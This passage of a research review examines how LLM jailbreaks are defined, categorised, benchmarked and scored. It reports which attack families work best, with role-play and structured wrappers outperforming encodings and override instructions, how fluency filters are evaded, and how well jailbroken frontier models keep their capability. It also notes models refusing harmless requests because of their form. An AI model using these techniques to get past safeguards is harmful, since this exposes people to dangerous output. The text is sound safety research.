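The outcome definition fits Rando and colleagues' argument that a jailbreaker has no reason to stay near any starting prompt, since harmful output is unacceptable whatever the user typed. Successful attacks range from role-play to gibberish. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences, because certified defences for images depended on knowing in advance how much an attacker could change the image.

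They also recognise that counting every input that leads to harmful output as a jailbreak would be too broad. A user could type "please repeat", followed by harmful text, and the model's reply would contain it. This reveals no meaningful new weakness, since the user already had the text. Rando and colleagues say researchers have no agreed standard for which prompts are valid attacks.

The example also weakens their premise. If repeating a text back to its owner is harmless but giving it to someone who lacks it is harmful, then whether an output is harmful depends partly on the input. Kim and colleagues allow for this in principle and fix $\mathcal{D}^*$ only because they are interested in text that is harmful whatever the prompt.

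Some companies' rules depend on the input too. OpenAI's policy, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it, is based mainly on whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. But if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it could give to someone else.

These exceptions show that the model should sometimes take the user's words into account, but a jailbreaker still gains nothing by keeping those words close to an original prompt. Rando and colleagues therefore seem right that distance from a starting prompt is not a natural limit. Attackers still face other limits, because the model has to understand the prompt and the prompt has to get past any filters.

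Rando and colleagues also consider the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless.

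They still see value in narrow problems with exact rules, as long as researchers say whether they are studying real security or trying to understand the science. The examples they suggest include jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded changes in a sentence. Such a rule gives a certificate a definite set to cover, but leaves open how many real attacks fall inside it.

### What can survive a disguise?

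"Intent" can refer to several things. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot is told not to reveal the recipe for the house soup, and a user disguises the request "What is the recipe for the house soup?" The disguised version might preserve the request's meaning, which is what the text asks for. It might preserve the user's goal, such as copying the soup at a rival restaurant. Or it might preserve the usability of the answer, meaning that somebody could cook the soup from it.

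| What happens | Does the text ask for the recipe? | Does the asker want to copy the soup? | Could someone cook from the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival cook asks in other words and gets the recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival asks in other words and gets an invented recipe | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rival asks several questions, each about one detail | No | Yes | Only by combining the answers |
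| A diner with an allergy asks one of the same questions | No | No | No |
| A diner asks for a poem and gets the recipe in verse | No | No | Yes |
| A diner pastes in the recipe and asks the chatbot to repeat it | No | No | Yes, but the diner already had it |

A judge who reads the response without knowing the real recipe may count the invented one as a jailbreak, because it looks like what the rival asked for. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) places success on a range from merely not refusing to giving a correct and complete answer that someone could act on. The paper's own tests use the strict end, but it doesn't present that as the only valid definition. A strict test would not count the invented recipe as a success, although the chatbot's willingness to answer may still be worth knowing about.

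When the rival splits the request into several questions, no single answer reveals the recipe. A relational judge who compares each answer with the plain request would count none of them as a success, and neither would an outcome judge, unless individual ingredients count as secrets. A judge could assess the whole series together, but the input would then be several prompts, and the defender would have to know which questions came from the same person.

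One of those questions might be "Is there celery in the soup?" The rival asks it to reconstruct the recipe, and the diner asks because celery makes them ill. A guardrail $f$ that reads only the text must treat them alike, because both inputs are the same $x$ and $f(x)$ has one value. To tell them apart, it would need more information, such as the user's earlier questions. Allowing the question helps both users, but blocking it to protect the recipe leaves the diner without an answer they need.

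The poem reveals the recipe although nobody tried to get it. It counts as a jailbreak under the outcome definition, and also under the formula of Xu and colleagues if someone compares it with the plain request. It doesn't count under *DARWIN*'s rule, because the prompt contains no request for the recipe. The formula would probably also count the repeated recipe, since the response contains exactly what would satisfy the plain request, so the relational definition doesn't solve the "please repeat" problem by itself.

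Yuan and colleagues give a real case in which the requested information stays the same but the apparent goal changes. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, for identical technical details about igniting fireworks material in two different wordings. The model answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when it read more like someone planning to do it. These responses are inconsistent if the decision should depend on the requested information. They are less clearly wrong if the model is supposed to judge what the user wants, but the wording was poor evidence of that because anybody could have sent either version.

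Even professional annotators would find the intent of some prompts hard to classify. For their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues used only the text of requests to sort them into benign, malicious and dual-use (apparently legitimate but possibly harmful in detail). They call intent "relatively subjective", giving the example of a request to exploit a software flaw, and say their classifier sometimes labelled a request malicious when it was arguably dual-use.

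### Which definition is more useful?

A relational definition gives researchers a baseline. They can send a model the plain request and the disguised one, judge both responses against the plain request, and attribute the difference to the disguise. Without the plain request, a high score might only mean that the model answers harmful questions even when they aren't disguised. Maple and colleagues' benchmark depends on this kind of pairing.

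Comparing requests in pairs can also reveal effects that cancel out in an average. Suppose the soup chatbot reveals the recipe for 12 of 100 plain requests and 20 of their disguised versions. The disguise might have made 15 requests start working and 7 stop working because the chatbot no longer understood them. A researcher who knows only the totals can't tell this apart from eight new successes and no losses.

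The definition also affects how a judge should work. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the response was both harmful and relevant to the request. They then compared several automated judges with these labels. One judge, which did not consider the original request, accepted 10% of the failures and missed 6% of the successes. Another judge used the same model with different instructions that included the request. It accepted only 3% of the failures but missed 42% of the successes.

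One would expect the lower rate of false successes from a judge that can recognise irrelevant answers. But Boreiko and colleagues attribute the first judge's better overall agreement with people to its instructions, which listed categories of harm. The comparison therefore can't show how much the request itself mattered.

Xu and colleagues found that judges also made mistakes for simpler reasons. Some relied on phrases such as "here is a tutorial", and some misclassified harmful content in a fictional setting. Their best judge, which combined several models, produced an attack success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. (Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this measure, although the judge's high F1 score of 0.99 suggests that few did.)

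The outcome definition is closer to what a defender wants to prevent. If a person gets dangerous instructions from a prompt written from scratch, the harm is the same whether or not a benchmark contains the plain version. Gilmer and colleagues mention an older distinction in spam research between a spammer who wants to get a *particular* message through a filter and one who will settle for *any* message. They also describe a troll who wants to get any objectionable image onto a social network. A relational definition fits the first spammer, and an outcome definition fits the second spammer and the troll.

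Developers have been moving towards judging outputs. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats safety as a matter of giving safe and informative responses instead of only refusing. Yuan and colleagues trained models with a reward for each response of

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A very helpful but clearly unsafe answer earns $1 \times 0 = 0$, while a safe answer that is only half as helpful earns 0.5. In a controlled comparison, this made a model safer on dual-use requests than training it to refuse did, and left safety on benign and malicious requests about the same. Both scores still take the prompt into account, so even this method doesn't treat safety as a property of the output alone.

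A developer may also care mainly about whether its own protections have failed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. In 2026 it published a draft scale of jailbreak severity, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic expects a shared scale to help developers decide which reports to handle first. A scale also avoids some problems of yes-or-no definitions, since leaking one ingredient need not count the same as leaking the whole recipe.

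The relational definition has a clear advantage for testing, provided that researchers also check that the answers are relevant and usable. But it leaves out too much for judging whether a system is safe, because a model could resist every disguised version of a benchmark's requests and still give harmful answers to prompts not derived from those requests.

### Limiting attackers to fluent text

Boreiko and colleagues propose a limit on jailbreaks that makes no reference to an original prompt. Their threat model allows only prompts that look enough like ordinary text. To measure this, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) in a collection of about a trillion tokens, including web pages, books and computer code. If $C$ is the number of times something occurs, the estimated chance that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$ is

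$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. A window of eight tokens contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

If every token in the window had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. Boreiko and colleagues require every window in the prompt to have a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. This is lenient, because a window fails only if the geometric mean of these chances is 1 in 38,276 or lower.

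The limit stopped nearly all attacks from the two methods that rely most on unnatural text until the researchers adapted those methods to it. After that, it reduced the strongest method's average success rate across ten models only from 89% to 82%, and the other adapted method's from 28% to 24%. Three methods that already produced fairly fluent prompts lost at most three percentage points. A stricter limit held the strongest method's success rate to roughly 25% in a test with 50 requests against one model, but it would reject about 5% of ordinary text, which most services would probably find unacceptable.

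This threat model is a partial answer to Rando and colleagues, because it restricts attackers without assuming that they start from a given prompt. It is also realistic if the defender runs the filter, because the filter gives jailbreakers a reason to make their prompts look normal.

But fluency is different from intent. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, which changes almost every word but keeps the meaning. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29.0% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, but none of the Chinese or Korean ones. The collection of text was officially English only, and Boreiko and colleagues also attribute the results to how tokenizers designed for English split other languages. The permitted set therefore often excludes the Finnish translation of a harmful request, but almost always includes a harmless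 English request for something completely different.

The fluent set can't serve as the perturbation set for a guardrail that reads prompts, because it contains nearly all ordinary requests. A guardrail that made the same decision on every prompt in the set would have to allow all of those requests or block them all. A defender could use the fluency limit to narrow another set, such as prompts that mean the same as a known harmful request, but would still need a way to describe that set.

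### How far does the malware parallel go?

Jailbreakers and malware writers can both change the form of an input as long as something useful remains, and neither has to start from an example the defender has seen. Researchers in both fields also use a test as a proxy for the property they care about. They use a sandbox report in place of a program's full behaviour, and a judge's verdict in place of the harm a response could do. A weak test, such as one that accepts any app that installs or any answer that isn't a refusal, makes attacks look more successful than they are.

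The parallel fails because that useful thing is in a different place in each case. A malicious program's file contains the instructions for what it does. Someone who knows nothing about its author can run it and watch it encrypt files, although the result may depend on the computer or on a distant server. A prompt usually doesn't contain the harmful knowledge, which the model has to supply. The same prompt can therefore produce a recipe from one chatbot, a refusal from a second and a made-up recipe from a third, without any change in its meaning or its author's goal.

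A prompt also conveys only part of its author's intent. The celery question doesn't include why the person wants to know. Software has this problem to some extent, since a company's technicians and an intruder may use the same program to control a computer remotely. But a researcher can still establish that two copies of the program do the same thing, whoever is using them. The comparable check for the celery question is whether two wordings request the same information, which wouldn't reveal the asker's purpose.

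This limits what a certificate could guarantee for a guardrail that reads single prompts. The asker's goal can't define the perturbation set, because the same text may serve several goals. Usability can't define it without reference to a particular model's answers, which may change whenever the developer updates the model. Sameness of meaning is a better candidate, because it is a relation between two texts. But even a perfect certificate based on meaning would guarantee only that the guardrail treats every rewording of the celery question alike, whether the diner or the rival asks it.

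## Which kinds of rewriting do jailbreak taxonomies describe?

A certificate based on sameness of meaning must specify which rewrites it covers. Jailbreak taxonomies could help because they sort known disguises into families. But they were designed for other purposes, such as explaining why safety training fails or building a fair test, so some of their families may be impossible to turn into perturbation sets.

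### Sorting jailbreaks by cause

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose two reasons why safety training fails. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts make it hard to do all three at once. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than the model learns to understand from its general training data, so the model may follow a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

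Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives by giving GPT-4 extra instructions about how to answer. GPT-4 complied with 8 of 32 harmful prompts under these instructions, and with none when they were reversed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for both causes is indirect, because they could not inspect the companies' models or training.

An attack that combined several techniques and exploited both causes worked on GPT-4 for 94% of the prompts, compared with 34% for an attack that only encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both causes as categories and adds "lack of robustness" and "mixed attacks". *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) finds both causes in long conversations, where the model keeps following instructions from turn to turn although its safety training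 included few such exchanges.

However, a cause does not define a fixed set of prompts, because which requests fall outside safety training depends on the model. A developer could take encoded requests out of this category by adding them to the training data, without changing the prompts. A certificate requires a description that refers only to the text of the prompts.

### Sorting by method, or by the finished prompt

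Xu and colleagues divide attacks into seven types by their dominant mechanism. Some types describe how an attacker finds the prompt, for example by using the target model's internal scores or by having another language model write and revise it. Others describe the prompt itself, the number of turns in the conversation, or the weakness the attack exploits. The same prompt could therefore belong to different types, depending on who or what produced it. This is a reasonable way to organise a survey, but it doesn't help with a certificate, which covers an input however the attacker found it.

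Taxonomies differ widely in where they place persuasion. Zeng and colleagues published a taxonomy devoted to it in 2024, while Xu and colleagues list the attack based on it under "strategy", together with personas and disguises that use computer code. *Guarding the Guardrails* makes persuasion one of seven families, alongside impersonation and obfuscation. A persuasive prompt may leave the request intact and only add reasons for granting it, so persuasion belongs with framing if attacks are classified by how they change the text.

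The taxonomy that comes closest to describing prompts alone is from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, classify attacks by how somebody manipulates a single prompt. ("Mechanism" here means how the prompt works on paper. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, describe the mechanisms behind such attacks as poorly understood.) The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower types, called leaves:

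- Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning. It covers one-off edits and edits designed for reuse.
- Encoding Abuse covers encodings and unusual characters, as well as wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format.
- Overt Carriers covers direct instructions to ignore the rules, and role-play or other templates.
- Composition and Ordering covers misleading context and requests assembled from fragments.

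MLCommons (2026) requires every prompt to go in exactly one leaf of its taxonomy, so that different organisations label the same prompt the same way. It presents this as groundwork for benchmarks that auditors can check for coverage.

The rule is hard to apply within the perturbation family. A paraphrase can count as a one-off edit or as one designed for reuse, and an annotator who sees only the prompt cannot always tell which the author intended.

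The rule also excludes prompts that combine several techniques when none of them dominates. Wei and colleagues found that combinations were the most effective attacks, and suggested that they may be the hardest to defend against. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) investigates whether a model that resists several techniques separately can still fail when an attacker uses them together. The taxonomy's seventeen leaves form 136 possible pairs, although many may make no sense or add nothing.

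Maple and colleagues also exclude multi-turn conversations and attacks that use several languages. Excluding multilingual attacks is odd, because in their own requirements they list translation among the main kinds of attack that a taxonomy should cover.

### Rules, budgets and open-ended rewrites

None of these taxonomies was designed to define a certified set, so the last column of the table below is an assessment of what each family would allow. A finite rule lets a computer produce every permitted version of a request. An edit budget limits how much text an attacker may change or add.

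| Family | What stays the same | What changes | Finite rule, edit budget or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spelling changes | The request and most of its characters | Letters, spacing or punctuation | Edit budget |
| Rewording | The meaning | Words and grammar | Finite rule for a fixed list of synonyms, otherwise neither |
| Role-play and framing | The harmful goal, and often the wording of the request | The supposed speaker, situation or reason for asking | Finite rule for a fixed template, otherwise neither |
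| Encoding | The whole request, once decoded | Almost every character | Finite rule for each known encoding |
| Wrappers and schemas | Usually the wording of the request | The format around the request, or the format of the answer | Finite rule for a fixed format, otherwise neither |
| Added text | The original request, word for word | What comes before or after it | Edit budget, if the addition is short |
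| Many-turn requests | The goal of the conversation | Every message, partly in response to the model's replies | Neither |

A rule suits encodings better than an edit budget does. For example, writing "What is the recipe for the house soup?" in capitals changes 29 of its 38 characters. The rule "write it in capitals" permits exactly one new version. A budget of 29 edits permits that version too, but it also permits "What is the soup?", which takes only 21 deletions and is no longer a request for the recipe.

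When a rule produces only a few versions, the defender can run the guardrail on each one. This gives an exact proof for those versions without needing a radius, but it covers only the encodings somebody thought to include.

Short additions fit a budget better because they leave the original request intact, but they can change what the user is asking for. If a customer asks for the soup recipe and adds "Only tell me if it isn't a secret", a guardrail that protects the recipe doesn't need to block the request. A budget of ten words includes this version along with the hostile ones, so the certified set is somewhat too broad.

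Role-play can also leave the original request intact, but the story around it may be many times longer. An edit budget large enough for the story would permit almost any prompt of similar length. A defender could write a finite rule for one published template, with a slot for the request, but anyone can write a new template that the rule doesn't cover.

Multi-turn requests are harder still, because the user may choose each message after reading the model's last reply. A perturbation set would have to contain whole conversations, including replies that differ between models.

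Ratings by Xu and colleagues, based on how many variants each attack produces for one harmful goal, fit this picture. All three attacks in the type that includes encodings and weaknesses in particular languages get the lowest rating, for fewer than ten variants. Four of the five many-turn attacks get the highest, for more than a hundred. However, the rating reflects how many variants an attack produces, not how many an attacker could choose from. Several attacks that search for a string of added text also get the lowest rating, although the number of possible strings is enormous.

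### What the MLCommons benchmark measured

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, applies the taxonomy. Maple and colleagues tested eight openly downloadable systems with 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, and then with disguised versions of those prompts. They implemented twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories. The results cover only eleven of these attacks because a limitation of the automated judge affected the one based on misleading context.

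The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues, in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, used in the project's first version. It is

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard. A positive gap means that a system was less safe under attack. In version 1.0, the unsafe share rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, so the average gap is

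$$88.92\% - 81.35\% = 7.57 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A response counts as unsafe if it gives practical help with the harmful act or, for most hazards, if it treats the act as acceptable. A response can therefore count as unsafe even if it is useless to an attacker.

In the earlier version, the average gap for text systems was 19.8 points, and MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. The lower figure in version 1.0 does not show that models have improved, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

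The new average also combines two very different groups. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged

$$\frac{8 \times 7.57 - 3 \times 21}{5} \approx -0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all of the average increase in unsafe responses therefore came from three small models. The researchers had used one of these, a version of Qwen 2.5, to help generate the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for others, so its increase may be overstated. Maple and colleagues describe the difference between large and small models as a preliminary finding.

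Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and both kinds of perturbation did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, only slightly above the rate for plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that giving a request a legitimate-looking frame or a structured format works better than changing its surface form.

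This result is awkward for certification because the kinds of change that best suit an edit budget did little in this test, while much more effective attacks came from categories that have no general rule. The taxonomy's top level also revealed little about an attack's success, since it puts wrappers in the same family as encodings, and role-play in the same family as direct instructions to ignore the rules. But most of the seven categories contain only one or two of the eleven attacks, so a different choice of attacks could change the order.

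The share of unsafe responses rose most for the requests that systems normally refuse most reliably. For violent crimes it rose from 1.56% (three of 192 responses) to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have more refusals to overcome where systems usually refuse, and that the unsafe share has less room to rise where it is already high. The baseline also depends on how they chose the seed prompts. They kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve systems in an earlier screening, then favoured those that most of the twelve had handled safely.

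The judge adds more uncertainty. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on the benchmark, because at that rate a system that never gave an unsafe answer would still appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, about twice the average measured under attack. The rate may be lower because more of the benchmark's responses are plain refusals, but Maple and colleagues give no separate figure for the benchmark.

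The Resilience Gap subtracts one rate from the other, so errors partly cancel only when they affect plain and disguised requests equally. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe answers to plain requests and 10% of safe answers to disguised ones, a perfectly safe system would have a gap of seven points.

### Why three systems looked safer under attack

The three systems that gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests, and so had negative gaps, were Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. These systems may be robust, but Maple and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish robustness from several less favourable explanations.

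A system may fail to understand the rewritten request. In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave two OpenAI models requests in a common encoding and asked for answers in the same encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safer than the more capable GPT-4 because it could not read the requests. It gave harmful answers to 3% of them and unclear responses to 91%, while GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and no unclear responses.

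This probably doesn't fully explain the new results. The systems with negative gaps are among the larger ones tested, and larger systems should generally be better at reading disguised text. Role-play and many wrappers also leave the request readable. MLCommons withholds each system's results by attack category, so outsiders can't check whether the negative gaps come mainly from encodings.

A system may reject a request because of its form, without considering its content. Wei and colleagues found an early case of this in Claude v1.3, which refused every harmful request they put into a role-play template but also refused a harmless one. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train a system to recognise the features of known jailbreaks, which would improve its Resilience Gap even if it became no better at recognising harm.

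A negative gap could also arise if the judge missed harmful content in encoded or unusually formatted replies. A small gap could be noise, because each system received only 264 plain requests. If 10% of the responses were unsafe, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 3.6 points either way.

Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would separate some of these explanations. A system that can't read the disguise would give a confused answer to a harmless request, and one that refuses because of the form would refuse it. If a system answered the harmless requests properly and refused only the harmful ones, its negative gap would be much better evidence of robustness. Maple and colleagues say they may test separately for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form and those triggered by the hazard.

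The difference also matters for certificates. A guardrail that blocks everything in a certain format would be easy to certify for harmful requests in that format, since its decision never changes, but it would also block every harmless request in that format.

### Known families and unknown ones

Maple and colleagues stop revising their taxonomy when every attack they have collected fits exactly one leaf and no new branch seems necessary. This shows that the taxonomy covers the collected attacks, which come mainly from English-language sources that appeared between 2015 and 2025, but not that it covers attacks nobody has described. They say that listing every possible attack is infeasible, and they include a procedure for adding branches for new attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also describes plans to expand its taxonomy as new techniques emerge.

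*JailbreakRadar* (2024) claims more confidently that its six categories "could cover most current jailbreak attacks". Even if true, this applied only to attacks of that time, and the categories came from 17 methods. One of the six, parameter-based attacks, leaves the original question unchanged, so a certificate for rewritten prompts would not stop such an attack.

A perturbation set with an exact boundary, such as "any addition of up to ten words after the request", includes versions that no attacker has tried. "Role-play" has no exact boundary, so somebody has to decide whether each new prompt counts. A defender can therefore test examples of role-play but cannot prove anything about all of it.

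New families can also appear when models improve. In 2023, GPT-4's responses to requests in one simple cipher were unclear 62% of the time, and Wei and colleagues expected that a later model might decode it reliably. Each new skill gives attackers another way to write a request, which safety training must then cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't recognise a harmful request in an encoding it can't decode.

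Defending against one family of attacks leaves the others available. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, but for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks Wei and colleagues tried succeeded. An average over attacks, such as the 18.65% in the MLCommons benchmark, therefore doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can keep trying different ones.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Defenders can use this estimate without a complete list of families. But it is only an upper limit, because somebody may find a cheaper method that the testers didn't try.

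## How much of the harmful purpose survives a jailbreak?

Many published success rates for jailbreaks are too high because early tests mostly did not measure whether the answer was useful. Later tests measure answer quality, and the most recent results suggest that disguising a request reduces it much less in strong models than in weak ones.

### From missing refusals to useful answers

The simplest tests of whether a jailbreak succeeded look for set phrases in the response. *GuidedBench* (2025) describes one that counts a jailbreak as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, and another that requires a phrase from a list of positive keywords. Neither checks whether the response answers the question.

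*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how misleading a reported success rate can be. Yong, Menghini and Bach had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, gives a language model the plain request and the response, and asks it to judge three things. Let $r$ be 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Let $s$ and $c$ be ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is, each given from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

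$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, as does a completely vague and unconvincing answer. An answer rated in the middle for specificity and at the top for convincingness scores 0.75.

Souly and colleagues compared this judge and several others with human raters. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and their median rating served as the correct answer. The last column of the table shows how well each judge's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

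| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the response is a refusal | 0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| Language model asked how harmful the response is | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

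The first two judges tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a researcher using them to find the most dangerous attack would probably have picked the wrong one. StrongREJECT did far better, although its average error rose to about 0.2 on responses that people considered at least partly harmful.

These tests have developed much like those for altered malware, where researchers moved from checking that an app installs to comparing traces of what it does.

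A jailbreak's measured success still depends heavily on how the responses are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests each, and scored the responses in three ways. Translation into rarely used languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a search for refusal phrases, 94 according to a trained classifier, and four according to a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and worst by the third. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

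A test of usefulness sometimes counts more successes than other tests. For an attack based on persuasion, the classifier counted 10 successes, while the StrongREJECT criteria counted 79. On one model, the phrase search counted that attack as successful for 46 of 50 requests, and the StrongREJECT criteria for all 50. Perhaps some useful answers included an apology, which the phrase search counted as a refusal. The judge may also have made mistakes, since Nguyen and colleagues had not validated it for this experiment.

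The number of attempts affects the result too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=1\%$, this reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2, an older model, each of their 50 requests 100 times without any disguise. On a single attempt, no request succeeded under either the phrase search or the StrongREJECT criteria. Over 100 attempts, every request succeeded at least once under the phrase search, and half did under the StrongREJECT criteria. By an informal reading of the responses, about 42% did. An attack that allows many attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request repeated as many times.

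Some researchers now check successes twice. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with disguised versions of 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent success independently judged again. The second check removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the first judge missed. Both kinds of error can be common, as they were for the judge in the MLCommons benchmark.

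### Questions with known answers

An answer can be specific and convincing enough to get full marks from a judge and still be wrong, like the invented soup recipe. A bad answer is also hard to attribute to the jailbreak, because the model might have done no better on the plain request if it hadn't refused.

Souly and colleagues tried to separate willingness from ability. They used jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and exam questions to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse them. In both cases, the jailbreaks that got the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement, because they counted refusals by searching for phrases. A jailbreak that merely confused the models would seem to overcome their refusals and would also produce bad answers. The loss of ability is still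 real, since neither model was declining to answer.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) went further by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used multiple-choice biology questions and mathematics problems from school to competition level. They instructed some models not to discuss the subject and trained others to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking.

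The rewording alone might have made the maths questions harder. To check this, the researchers also wrote harmless versions about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept a question only if the model solved its harmless version.

They could then compare the same model with and without a jailbreak. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the jailbreak tax is

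$$\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that they reduced accuracy by up to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, but under an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, its accuracy fell by about 91%, to roughly 8%. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy. One of these just added an instruction that cancelled the ban on answering, so neither the ban nor lifting it explains the large losses.

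An attack's tax had no clear relation to how often it got past the refusal, so an attack that usually gets past can still be nearly useless. Suppose a model normally gets 94% of questions right. An attack that gets past the refusal 95% of the time with a tax of 90% yields correct answers to about 9% of questions. One that gets past only 20% of the time but has no tax yields about 19%. The calculation resembles multiplying malware's evasion rate by its functional rate.

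The tax is less reliable when an attack seldom works, because $J$ covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, while $B$ covers all of them. One attack got past the refusal on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. If those happened to be easy, its tax would look too low.

Two other findings would have reassured defenders, because they made it seem possible that disguises would always make models less useful. Larger Llama models, with up to 405 billion parameters, did not lose less performance than smaller ones. Harder problems did not clearly lead to larger losses either, and the two attacks that reduced performance most overall did the most damage on the school problems.

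### A smaller tax for stronger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found otherwise in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. Nineteen put the request into a cipher, and the rest used methods such as role-play. The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks chosen to test biological knowledge and reasoning.

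An attacker who has a jailbreak can still choose how to ask the question, for example by telling the model to reason step by step. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. For jailbreak $j$, benchmark $b$, model $m$ and way of asking $s$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(j,b,m)=\max_s \mathrm{Acc}(j,b,m,s).$$

They calculated the accuracy without a jailbreak, $\mathrm{Acc}_0(b,m)$, in the same way. The relative loss is

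$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(j,b,m)}{\mathrm{Acc}_0(b,m)}.$$

The table gives averages over the five benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report the losses in the top and bottom rows, and the other figures are calculated from their published accuracies. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with one | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
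| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
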